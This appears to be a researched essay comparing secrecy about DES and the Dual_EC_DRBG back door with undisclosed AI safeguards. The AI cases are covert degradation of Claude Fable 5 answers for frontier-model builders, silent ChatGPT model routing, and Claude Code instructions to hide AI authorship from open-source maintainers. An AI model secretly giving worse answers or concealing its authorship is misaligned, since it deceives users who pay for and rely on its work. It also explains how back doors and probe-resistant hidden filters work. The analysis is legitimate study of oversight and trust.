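The DES tables make such predictions unreliable. Any given input difference produces a particular output difference for at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, so a guess is right at most a quarter of the time. Coppersmith shows that the design also forces the attacker to guess the output differences of at least 1.6 tables per round on average. The best attack has to predict about 12 rounds, or about 19 tables, and the chance of guessing all of them correctly is less than one in 270 billion. Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher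 needs about 160 trillion chosen messages. It is theoretically faster than trying every key, but hardly anyone could get a bank's computer to encrypt that much material on request.

DES was much more resistant to differential cryptanalysis than a cipher with randomly chosen tables, and even small changes to it could make it far weaker. This strongly suggested that its designers had known about the attack, and Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known by 1974. IBM published nothing because the attack worked against many ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, it became convinced that publishing the design criteria would also reveal the attack, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries.

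Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against his criteria. Researchers had already worked out several of the criteria from the tables alone.

Biham and Shamir's discovery came about 14 years after the first public workshop, and Coppersmith gave the reasons four years after that. The NSA could hardly have cleared its name sooner without giving up the secret. It could tell a few trusted outsiders, as it did with the Senate, but they could not pass on the evidence that would have convinced everyone else.

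The secrecy may have harmed people who never used DES. NTT, the Japanese telephone company, designed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version by comparing pairs of related messages. In 1990 Sean Murphy published a differential attack on the four-round version that needed only 20 messages chosen by the attacker. NTT might have designed a better cipher if IBM had published what it knew about such attacks. The secrecy may have benefited the NSA by leaving foreign ciphers weak.

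The critics' suspicion of the tables was therefore wrong, but they were right that the key was too short. In 1998 a machine that cost $220,000 found a DES key in a few days, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. Because the key length was public, people could respond before then. Academics proposed triple-DES, which uses the same mathematics with a longer key, in 1985, and users with more sensitive data adopted it.

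Distrust did little to stop people from using DES, which by the early 1990s was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, but it did attract scrutiny. Schneier says the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break DES or at least understand the NSA's change to it. The agency lost its near-monopoly on expertise as a result, although George said it had gained a great deal from seeing the outsiders' work. Secrecy about the reasons for the change encouraged this research, but publishing the algorithm must have helped too, because researchers couldn't have studied a cipher they didn't have.

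### The random-number standard

Encryption also needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict a key can decrypt the data it protects. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One was the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG), which the NSA had promoted.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a number, but it can't feasibly find the number from the result. At each step the generator takes a secret internal number *s*. It uses *s*P to make the next internal number and makes its output from *s*Q, dropping a few bits.

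If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can take some output, try every possible value of the missing bits, and recover *s*Q. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *s*P, which reveals the next internal number and therefore everything the generator will produce until someone restarts it with fresh randomness.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated this with points they had chosen themselves, using only 32 bytes of output. They couldn't show that the NSA knew *d* for the official points, because finding *d* is as hard as breaking the mathematics that the generator relies on. Testing the output could not show whether anyone held *d* either. Researchers had found that the output was not quite random, but that was a separate fault.

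The NSA could have prevented the suspicion by deriving P and Q with a published procedure, for example from the digits of π. Cryptographers often choose constants this way, which leaves the designer little room to hide anything. The standard did not explain where P and Q came from.

Members of an earlier standards committee had known about the possible weakness, and the standard allowed users to generate their own points. But a product had to use the official points to get government certification. The security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its toolkits in 2004. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed method.

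By then Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked a large number of the agency's documents. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that they appeared to confirm that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that NIST dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance the following April. In announcing the final removal in 2015, NIST referred only to concerns that the algorithm might contain an exploitable weakness. That year the NSA's research director called the agency's failure to drop support for the algorithm "regrettable", but did not admit to a back door. The *Times* never released the memos behind its conclusion, but few cryptographers now believe in an innocent explanation.

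The disclosures also cast doubt on the NSA's earlier assurances. According to Route Fifty, George had told the security professionals at his 2011 talk on DES that the NSA probably lacked the skill to hide anything in it that they would have missed. At the time, a standard with an apparent back door had been in force for nearly five years. Outsiders had found the weakness, as he said they would, but they had not been able to prove who held the key to it or get the standard withdrawn. The disclosures did not affect the mathematical case for the DES tables, but they made any claim that rested on the NSA's word alone much harder to accept.

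NIST suffered too, even though the leaked documents implicated the NSA. It said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, and it responded to the concerns by reviewing how it developed all its cryptographic standards. This response is good evidence of institutional damage, although nobody measured how much cryptographers trusted either agency before and after.

The secret change to the DES tables was harmless to users, so the alarm about it came almost entirely from concealment. But Dual_EC_DRBG hid a back door that was itself harmful. Disclosing it would not have reassured people, since nobody would knowingly have used a back door.

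### Open competitions

Before Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST had already chosen an encryption standard through an open competition. In 1997 it asked the world's cryptographers to propose a successor to DES. Teams published and explained their designs, and other cryptographers, including competing teams, publicly tried to break them. The winning design, by two Belgian cryptographers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. People who had been suspicious of DES praised the process, largely because they no longer had to take the NSA's word about the result.

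Such a contest needs skilled cryptographers outside government. The standards bureau had also invited proposals for DES, in 1973 and 1974, but received very few usable ones because hardly anyone outside government and IBM knew enough about cryptography. By 1997 cryptography was a large academic field, which the argument over DES had helped to create.

Public documents and comment periods are not enough by themselves. The text of Dual_EC_DRBG was public and researchers criticised it before and after publication, yet it remained a standard for seven more years. The process that chose the successor to DES also had competing designs, so NIST could respond to a serious criticism of one by choosing another.

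### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hall and colleagues draw on this kind of experience to argue that AI developers should be more open. They don't ask companies to publish every detail, but they think designers who rely mainly on secrecy get a false sense of security, and that their systems get worse over time because outsiders can't criticise them. They also argue that public scrutiny matters most for technologies people can't avoid, such as banking systems, even if few customers would understand the results.

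DES held up after differential cryptanalysis, the attack its designers had guarded against, became public. Its strength therefore didn't depend on their keeping their reasoning secret. An AI developer could test a secret safeguard in a similar way by giving outside testers the full design and seeing whether the safeguard still worked. If it did, the developer could publish the design with little loss of protection. Otherwise, the safeguard would protect users only while its design stayed secret.

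Many AI safeguards would probably fail if their designs were public. A cipher's designers can keep only the key secret, and change it if someone steals it. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has no equivalent of a key, because attackers want to learn the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. This weakens the case for complete openness about filters, but not the case for letting independent experts examine them.

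Some secrets in AI also resemble differential cryptanalysis more than a back door. A method for defeating the safeguards of many models would endanger systems that its discoverer doesn't control. Telling the models' developers privately before publishing works best when they can fix the flaw. If they can't, publication may help attackers for a long time, but if the discoverer stays silent, other developers may repeat the mistake, as NTT did.

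The comparison is least encouraging on whether outsiders can tell improvements from sabotage. The DES tables contain 512 small numbers, and the public took more than a decade to see what they were for. A large AI model contains billions of numbers, and nobody can read its purposes from them. Hall and colleagues note that people can often study such systems only through their inputs and outputs. That kind of testing could not reveal who held the key to Dual_EC_DRBG. If a developer quietly retrains a model and says the change makes it safer, outsiders can check how it behaves on the questions they think to ask, but they have much less chance of ruling out a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. The covert safeguards in some AI products raise this problem.

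An open competition to build the most capable models would also be impractical, since few organisations can afford to enter, and it might speed up the race that worries many safety researchers. Competitions for filters, tests and monitoring methods would be much cheaper. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws found. The organiser would therefore need to pay people to attack the entries, as well as paying for the entries themselves.

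## Experiments, surveys and strategy games on how people react to secrecy

Nobody measured how much trust the NSA lost over the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, and even a good measurement would have mixed anger at the secrecy with anger at the back door. Experimenters can separate the two by describing the same action to everyone and telling only some people that it was secret. Most such experiments concern military operations and diplomacy, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react to secrecy by AI developers. Strategy games in which players run AI companies are closer to the subject, but the players decide what to hide, so it is harder to tell what effect the secrecy had.

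### Secret operations and their results

Americans tend to tell pollsters that they dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll of 1,000 adults about how to keep Iran from producing a nuclear weapon, more people supported direct military action than covert action. Polls about Nicaraguan rebels in 1985 and the drug war in Colombia in 1990 also found little support for covert methods. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive*, warns that these answers may not reflect a dislike of secrecy itself, because people may think that covert operations usually fail or use unsavoury methods. A poll on whether AI developers should publish their safety tests would have the same problem, because some people would say yes because they value openness, and others because they assume that a company willing to publish its tests has a safer product.

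Myrick ran three online survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Everyone read about two foreign crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government told the public about its intervention in one story and kept it completely secret in the other. People rated their approval from 1 to 7, learned whether the operation had succeeded, and rated it again. The table gives the changes in points on that scale.

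| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the result | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret or open | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Secret or open, with some people told that the public opposed intervention | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Open, or secret although military experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the result | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

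In the first two experiments, people rated an open operation about 4.2, close to neutral, and a secret one about 3.6 before learning the result. The result then affected their ratings much more than secrecy did. Myrick's estimates for the first experiment imply a final score of about 4.2 for a secret success and 3.2 for an open failure. People might have given the result extra weight because they heard it last and answered the same question twice. Myrick therefore repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 adults who gave only one rating, at the end, and the effect of secrecy was even smaller.

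People disliked secrecy most when it served no purpose, and they still held it against the government when the operation succeeded. That comparison is between separate samples, but Myrick recruited them in the same way. She had also expected people to mind secrecy more when the operation used soldiers or went against public opinion, but found no evidence of either.

The reason for the secrecy matters in diplomacy too. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment in which people read different official justifications for negotiating in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. By analogy, keeping models from training on test questions is a fairly acceptable reason for an AI developer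 to hide them, but avoiding embarrassment over a test result isn't. However, outsiders who already distrust the developer may not believe whatever reason it gives.

*Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) found that even the citizens who valued transparency most weighed it against the practical benefits they saw in covert action. Respondents were also more favourable to covert interventions against other democracies than theorists had assumed.

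Two features of Myrick's design probably make secrecy look less harmful than it would be for an AI product. Her respondents learned about the secrecy from the researcher at the start of the story, so they never felt duped in the way Pozen expects of people who discover a deep secret. The secret operations took place abroad, whereas a covert safeguard acts on the customer, who may have paid for the product and relied on its answers. Myrick also measured approval of an action, not willingness to believe the next thing the government says.

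### Secrecy as a sign of quality

Secrecy can also make people more trusting. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments on *The Secrecy Heuristic*, the tendency to judge information as better because it is secret. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending foreign political candidates. In another, people judged documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council as higher in quality when they were secret.

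*Do You Wanna Know a Secret*, the researchers' essay for The New York Times, describes one of the experiments, in which people read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should act to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had since released both papers, so the secrecy was only a label. The essay also says that people thought national security decisions were wiser and better reasoned when they believed the decisions were based on secret information.

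People have some reason to give secret information more weight. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog on intelligence analysis, lists among the paper's explanations that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. A spy may have learned something that reporters can't. But the same habit would help an official or an AI company that defends a decision by citing evidence it can't show anyone.

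This seems to conflict with the case of DES, where a Senate committee's secret evidence did not end suspicion. The audience may explain the difference. The cryptographers were experts who already suspected the NSA, while most people who read a short policy paper in an experiment have neither the expertise nor a grievance. An AI company's claim that its secret tests went well may therefore reassure the public more than it reassures safety researchers, though the experiments didn't compare such groups.

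A government can reveal part of a secret and still get some of the benefit of secrecy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise public support for the use of force, because people infer from them that the policy will succeed. It examines this with two survey experiments on nationally representative samples.

Secrecy might also make a rival's capability look better than it is. A competitor that hears a company has a powerful tool for finding software flaws might overrate the tool because it is unreleased. The experiments give this only weak support, because they concerned information held by people's own government rather than by a rival. The effect would also apply only to shallow secrets, where outsiders know that something is being kept from them.

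### How rivals read each other's defences

Approval at home matters less for an arms race than what people on the other side think. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people overlook how their own side's defensive steps look to the other side, as the security dilemma requires. They found evidence of this thinking in both countries, and it was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

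One common remedy is to ask people to look at a dispute from the rival's point of view. This changed which policies people favoured, but it often made them favour escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the paper, it can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. Someone who seriously imagines being the rival may conclude that the rival means to fight. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how American and Chinese observers perceive each other, thinks taking the other's perspective is necessary, but warns that American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China and that Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial.

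Bell and Quek (2025) tried other remedies in parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts appeared to reduce the sense of threat easily.

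The result about defensive weapons is the most relevant to secret defensive work, because critics of secrecy rely on Jervis's distinction when they ask developers to let others see their defensive projects. Reminding people of the distinction in a survey didn't help much. But a sentence in a questionnaire is a very weak substitute for an inspection, and the respondents were members of the public, who would never see the inspectors' report. The experiment is therefore better evidence against public statements of defensive intent than against verification.

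Laboratory games give people something to lose, usually money. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which a side that means no harm can build trust by cooperating in ways that a hostile side would avoid. Players responded to such signals in the expected direction, but they cooperated significantly less often than the model predicted, and reassurance depended heavily on how much they trusted each other beforehand. If the same is true of AI developers, disclosure will be most reassuring between companies that are already on fairly good terms and least reassuring between the American and Chinese governments, where the danger is greater.

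*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) comes closest to separating the effect of hiding a capability from the effect of the capability itself. It uses games to isolate two of the standard explanations of why rational states fight: private information, such as a state's knowledge of its own strength, and the commitment problem, which arises when power is shifting. A state that will soon be much stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit that strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. In the games, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Private information did not significantly change how often conflict occurred while power was shifting.

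This result supports the view that a rival's alarm comes mostly from what a capability will let its owner do. A laboratory close to a dominant AI system would have trouble reassuring its rivals even if it opened all its files, because they would still have to trust its future conduct. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there was none. Private information in a game is also not quite the same as a secret that someone discovers, because players know from the rules that the other side may be hiding something, so nobody feels betrayed.

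Making a sacrifice to show that a message is sincere doesn't always work either. In another set of experiments, Quek (2016) found that players who were strongly determined to stand firm were more likely to give up something of value to prove it, but their opponents backed down less than these players had expected. Those games were about threats, but companies that pay outside testers to vouch for their safety work might similarly overestimate how much an expense that feels large to them will impress others.

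### Playing the AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between AI projects. It can hide either decision from the other teams, and the facilitator then works out the result privately. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

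Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the theft of trained models or research secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games", though they give no count. Teams usually stole in secret, and victims often found out near the end of the game that their lead was worthless. Most teams also behaved well in public while cheating in private. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing AI capabilities until all the safety research was complete, then secretly continue the work.

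In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The typical example is a joint cyber operation by China and the Chinese company Tencent against a project at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The attackers had learned of the project through published research or espionage and acted because they knew the leader was close, so successfully keeping the project secret would have protected it. This fits Quek's finding about the commitment problem, and the racing models in which everyone becomes more reckless when they can see that the gap is narrow.

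Even when all the research was public, the technology companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the final system together, secrecy undermined the agreement. The facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with significant research capacity still cheated.

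The most suggestive comparison is between military strength and the ability to attack computers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. One explanation they offer is that states inevitably build armies in public but can often build cyber capabilities in private. If that is right, it would directly support the claim that concealment itself causes alarm. But they also remark that players seemed to think a cyber attack violated fewer norms than a military one. This could explain the difference without secrecy, because a weapon that people feel freer to use is more destabilising even when others can see it.

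Companies also cut corners on safety as the end of the game approached. Facilitators almost always asked the team about to deploy a transformative system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did. Players knew the arguments for caution, since many worked in AI or were training to, and companies in the game spent much of their time urging governments to take safety seriously. Unequal access to safety research made things worse. Access was unequal partly because teams kept some research private when publishing it might have leaked clues about capabilities. In 2018, MIRI gave the same reason for its own secrecy.

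These observations are useful but weak evidence about how often such things would happen outside the game. The three facilitators designed the game, resolved the players' moves, and later wrote up what they remembered. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Theft was common partly because the rules made it a standard move and cyber power counted towards victory. Players also risked nothing personally by stealing a rival's model, whereas a real executive could go to prison. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, so the Chinese leaders in the game usually behaved as Westerners imagined they would.

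The sessions do show that people who know the field readily think of theft, deception and pre-emptive attack once the rules allow them. To test the effect of secrecy itself, facilitators would have to run the same scenario many times, hiding research in randomly chosen sessions and leaving it visible in the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own role-playing exercises, so that people can compare the lessons. Other teams' exercises are needed because Gruetzemacher's three facilitators regularly exchanged notes, so their impressions are not independent.

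### From attitudes to decisions

The common objection to survey experiments, that ordinary people don't think like presidents and generals, is weaker than it sounds. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) combined 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave the same treatment to political elites and to the public. He found that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. Many of the gaps in their attitudes come from differences in basic characteristics rather than from elites' expertise.

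A better objection is that surveys measure opinions rather than decisions. Myrick asked people whether they approved of what a government had done, which they could answer without having to act. A rival laboratory that learns of a hidden project has to decide whether to hire more researchers, buy more computing power or shorten its safety tests. Its executives may find the secrecy normal, since they keep secrets too, and still speed up because of what the project can do. Others might be outraged but lack the money to respond. Myrick notes that survey experiments alone can't reveal the psychology of leaders or the bureaucratic process behind important decisions.

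Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), including Kertzer, ran a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's determination. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. This is a reason to doubt that openness after the fact can undo a bad first impression. If a committee of officials first learns of a hidden AI programme through a leak and decides that its owner is bent on winning, later disclosures may not change its view much. However, the experiment didn't involve secrecy, and real committees have months to reconsider.

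Leaders' reactions also depend on who advises them. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the debate, whatever the president's own leanings. The defence industry similarly influenced the Soviet response to Star Wars. Knowing whether an AI company's chief executive listens mainly to the safety team or the product team would probably help predict its reaction to a competitor's secret more than surveying its staff would.

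Public opinion could still influence governments indirectly, by making leaders fear the voters, but leaders often misjudge what voters think. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of surveys, covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. Elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist and inward-looking than it was. A government that tried to follow public opinion on AI secrecy might therefore act on a view that most of the public didn't hold.

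Customers can leave a company that upsets them, so surveys of users may predict fairly well whether a covert safeguard will lose it subscribers. Such surveys are much less useful for predicting the reactions of its rivals, who may even be pleased by the complaints.

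## Undisclosed safeguards in AI products

Customers objected to a covert safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours of the model's release on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Wednesday evening Anthropic had promised to make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. Three earlier measures, one in ChatGPT and two in Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, had quite different purposes.

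### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the public version. If a user asked for help with hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

Anthropic handled requests differently when someone seemed to be building a frontier language model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic's examples of such work included designing specialised chips and building the systems that spread training over many computers. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original passage, which listed three possible methods. Anthropic could change the wording of the request, push the model's internal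 calculations in a chosen direction, or apply small adjustments made by extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

The policy was therefore public from the day of release, along with its purpose, methods and estimated reach. Anthropic hid only its use in individual cases, so nobody could find out whether it had weakened a particular answer. But the policy was described on page 13 of a 319-page system card, and a customer who hadn't read that page had no reason to suspect that answers might be weakened.

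Some journalists made the policy sound more secret than it was. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed the model behaving oddly and that the documentation didn't mention the restriction, but the outcry began when people read the documentation. Engadget and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also described the first version as a switch to a weaker model, which Anthropic had ruled out in the original passage. This mistake probably made the policy sound milder, since an older model would still give its best answer even if users weren't told about the switch.

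### Why Anthropic did it, and what critics said

In its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It is uncertain how serious this risk is. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore the rule.

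A spokesperson later gave Fortune a national security reason. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips, because the United States and its allies were ahead in chips and the software that runs on them. All these reasons could be sincere, but a reader who already suspected a commercial motive would have noticed that the restriction also hindered Anthropic's competitors, and that the company had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release.

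*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who disagree about much else, including safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to justify monopolies. If he was right, the policy harmed other organisations that ask for restrictions on safety grounds, including ones that hid nothing. Ball knows the policy world well, but this was his immediate judgment, not a measurement of opinion.

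Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected mainly to the secrecy. He told Understanding AI that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Other critics worried that academic researchers would be unable to measure what Fable 5 could do. Customers pay for each request, and some feared they had paid for deliberately poor work, according to Engadget.

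Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model to advance its own research while hindering everyone else's, which a notice would not change. He argued that the most advanced AI would keep improving and the balance of power would become more unequal. Howard proposed that the laboratory with the best model let everyone else have it but not use it for its own frontier research. This would slow the leader and help the others catch up. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race can make everyone less careful, so Howard's plan might reduce Anthropic's power but make the race riskier. Anthropic's plan could lengthen its lead, but a longer lead adds safety only if the leader uses it to be careful.

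Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, made a similar complaint about competition, saying in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that he felt Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the restriction was too broad and feared that scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. In response to such worries, Anthropic said the restriction would not affect the great majority of coding and machine-learning work.

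### What changed after the reversal

The company apologised on Wednesday for making "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, requests that triggered the filter would go to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did, and users would see a notice every time. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal that stated the reason, unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

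According to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. Its spokesperson warned Fortune that users of the new version might see more false alarms while the company refined the filters. Neither announcement gave a figure for false alarms.

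The notices addressed Lambert's complaint about not being told, but not Howard's or Brown's complaints. Neyshabur's complaint may have become stronger, since a wider filter catches more innocent research. Willison welcomed the notices but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction entirely. So part of the anger was about secrecy and part would have existed anyway. Nobody counted how many complaints remained after Wednesday, and a drop would not have clearly shown that secrecy had caused them, because Anthropic had also apologised.

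The restrictions Anthropic disclosed also caused trouble. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the biology filter moved him to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also stored customers' requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days so that its new filters could work, and for up to two years if it found a breach of its rules. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of this data storage. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that, soon after the release, Anthropic also had a weeks-long dispute over the model with the US government, which had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later lifted the restrictions.

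None of these critics claimed that a rival had sped up its work or cut its safety testing because of the hidden limit. The episode is good evidence that a covert safeguard can cause distrust, but it isn't evidence of escalation.

### ChatGPT's change of model

OpenAI began rerouting ChatGPT conversations in September 2025 to protect users. The month before, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT had sued the company. In a blog post about acute distress on 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

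Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many liked for its warmth, noticed that the tone of some replies had changed. Some examined the technical data sent with the replies and found that another model had written them. They also reported that fairly ordinary emotional messages could cause the switch. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said publicly that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

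Many of these users were already upset that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August, and had given it back to paying customers only after they protested. Some now suspected that the company was taking it away again without telling them. Others objected to a company judging their emotional state and overruling an adult's choice, and would have objected even if every message had carried a notice.

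OpenAI kept the routing. In early October it said that it had made its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, better at recognising distress and that it would send the sensitive parts of conversations to that model. ChatGPT would still name the active model only when asked.

Anthropic's argument about probing would hardly have helped OpenAI here, because anyone who wanted to map the filter could ask which model was answering. Leaving out the notice kept that information only from people who didn't think to ask. A better defence is that people in distress might feel embarrassed or rejected if told that a system had judged them fragile, but OpenAI could have shown the model's name beside each reply without mentioning distress.

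OpenAI's routing was also less harmful than Anthropic's Fable 5 limit in one respect, because OpenAI sent people to a model it thought would answer them better, while Anthropic set out to make answers worse. Someone who got a reply from the wrong model might find it cold, but had less reason to suspect it was deliberately unhelpful.

### Decoys and hidden authorship in Claude Code

Anthropic accidentally published much of Claude Code's source code in an ordinary update on 31 March 2026. Programmers copied the code and found two measures in it that drew wide attention.

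The first could insert descriptions of nonexistent tools into the exchanges between Claude Code and the model. It was apparently a defence against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A competitor that recorded these exchanges for training would also train its model on the false descriptions.

The second was a set of instructions that Claude Code received when Anthropic staff used it to contribute to public software projects. The instructions told the model to leave out internal information, such as the names of unreleased models, and any mention that an AI had helped, including the line that normally credits Claude as a co-author.

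Some programmers who read the code thought that news coverage overstated both discoveries. Anthropic could turn the decoys on or off with a setting, so their presence in the code did not show that every customer received them. The authorship instructions applied only to Anthropic employees, and much of their text was about keeping the names of unreleased products confidential, as any software company would want.

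This objection is convincing about the decoys, because they did not target customers and a decoy works only while the copier can't tell it from the real thing. They would be harmful if they made the model's answers worse for honest users, but the leaked code was not enough to determine whether that happened.

It is less convincing about authorship. The volunteers who maintain public software were not told when an AI wrote a contribution, and many of them want to know because they may review it differently or have rules against it. Anthropic could have protected its product names and still disclosed that an AI had helped. So hiding the authorship was hardly a safeguard, at least for the people it affected.

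Both measures were deep secrets, since outsiders learned of them only through the leak. On Pozen's account, people should feel more duped by such discoveries than by a policy in a system card. Yet Anthropic's statement about the leak addressed only the accident, which it blamed on human error in packaging the update, while its published policy on Fable 5 led it to apologize within two days. The Fable 5 limit probably drew a stronger response because it threatened the quality of answers that the critics themselves relied on. The attention a secret attracts seems to depend on whom it affects as well as how deep it is.

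### Harder to probe, harder to trust

Anthropic's argument for hiding the Fable 5 limit is logically sound. A tester learns from each visible refusal that a request crossed the line, and with enough refusals can work out roughly where the line is. The developer then has to draw the line well short of anything dangerous, which blocks more innocent requests. If the filter gives no sign, the tester learns less and the developer can draw the line closer to what is dangerous.

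The strength of the argument depends on who is being kept out. Anthropic was worried about organisations that build frontier models. These employ experts and constantly measure whether their systems work, so they are among the most likely to notice bad advice, especially after reading in a public document that Anthropic might give it. A student or a small academic group would find it much harder to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Hiding the limit may therefore have worked less well against its intended targets than against people caught by accident. This is less true if the weakening was subtle, which nobody outside the company could judge.

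The figure of 0.03 percent of requests also understates the loss of trust. Suppose that Fable 5 gets one in ten difficult requests wrong on its own, and that the safeguard spoils every answer it touches. For an average customer, the chance that a given bad answer was due to the safeguard is about 0.3 percent, which is small enough to ignore. But Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in a few organisations. If those organisations sent 1 percent of all traffic, the safeguard would touch 3 percent of their requests and account for about 24 percent of their bad answers. If they sent only 0.1 percent, it would touch 30 percent of their requests and account for about 81 percent of their bad answers.

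These proportions are only illustrative. But a machine learning researcher would not know which group Anthropic had put them in, so they would have to treat any strange answer in their field as possible sabotage. The AI research firm SemiAnalysis soon complained that filters were affecting its work on chips, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. While some filters were hidden, an outsider could not easily tell whether such a problem came from a filter, a mistake by the model or a badly worded request. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes had made Claude Code worse, so some customers were already inclined to suspect the company.

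Visible safeguards let people keep accurate records. The system card reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a filter stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. A tester who can see these switches can report them with the score and examine the other trials separately. If the limits were hidden, the tester would get a lower score without knowing why, and might wrongly conclude that the model was weak at the task. This would matter particularly to safety researchers, who use such scores to judge how dangerous a model is.

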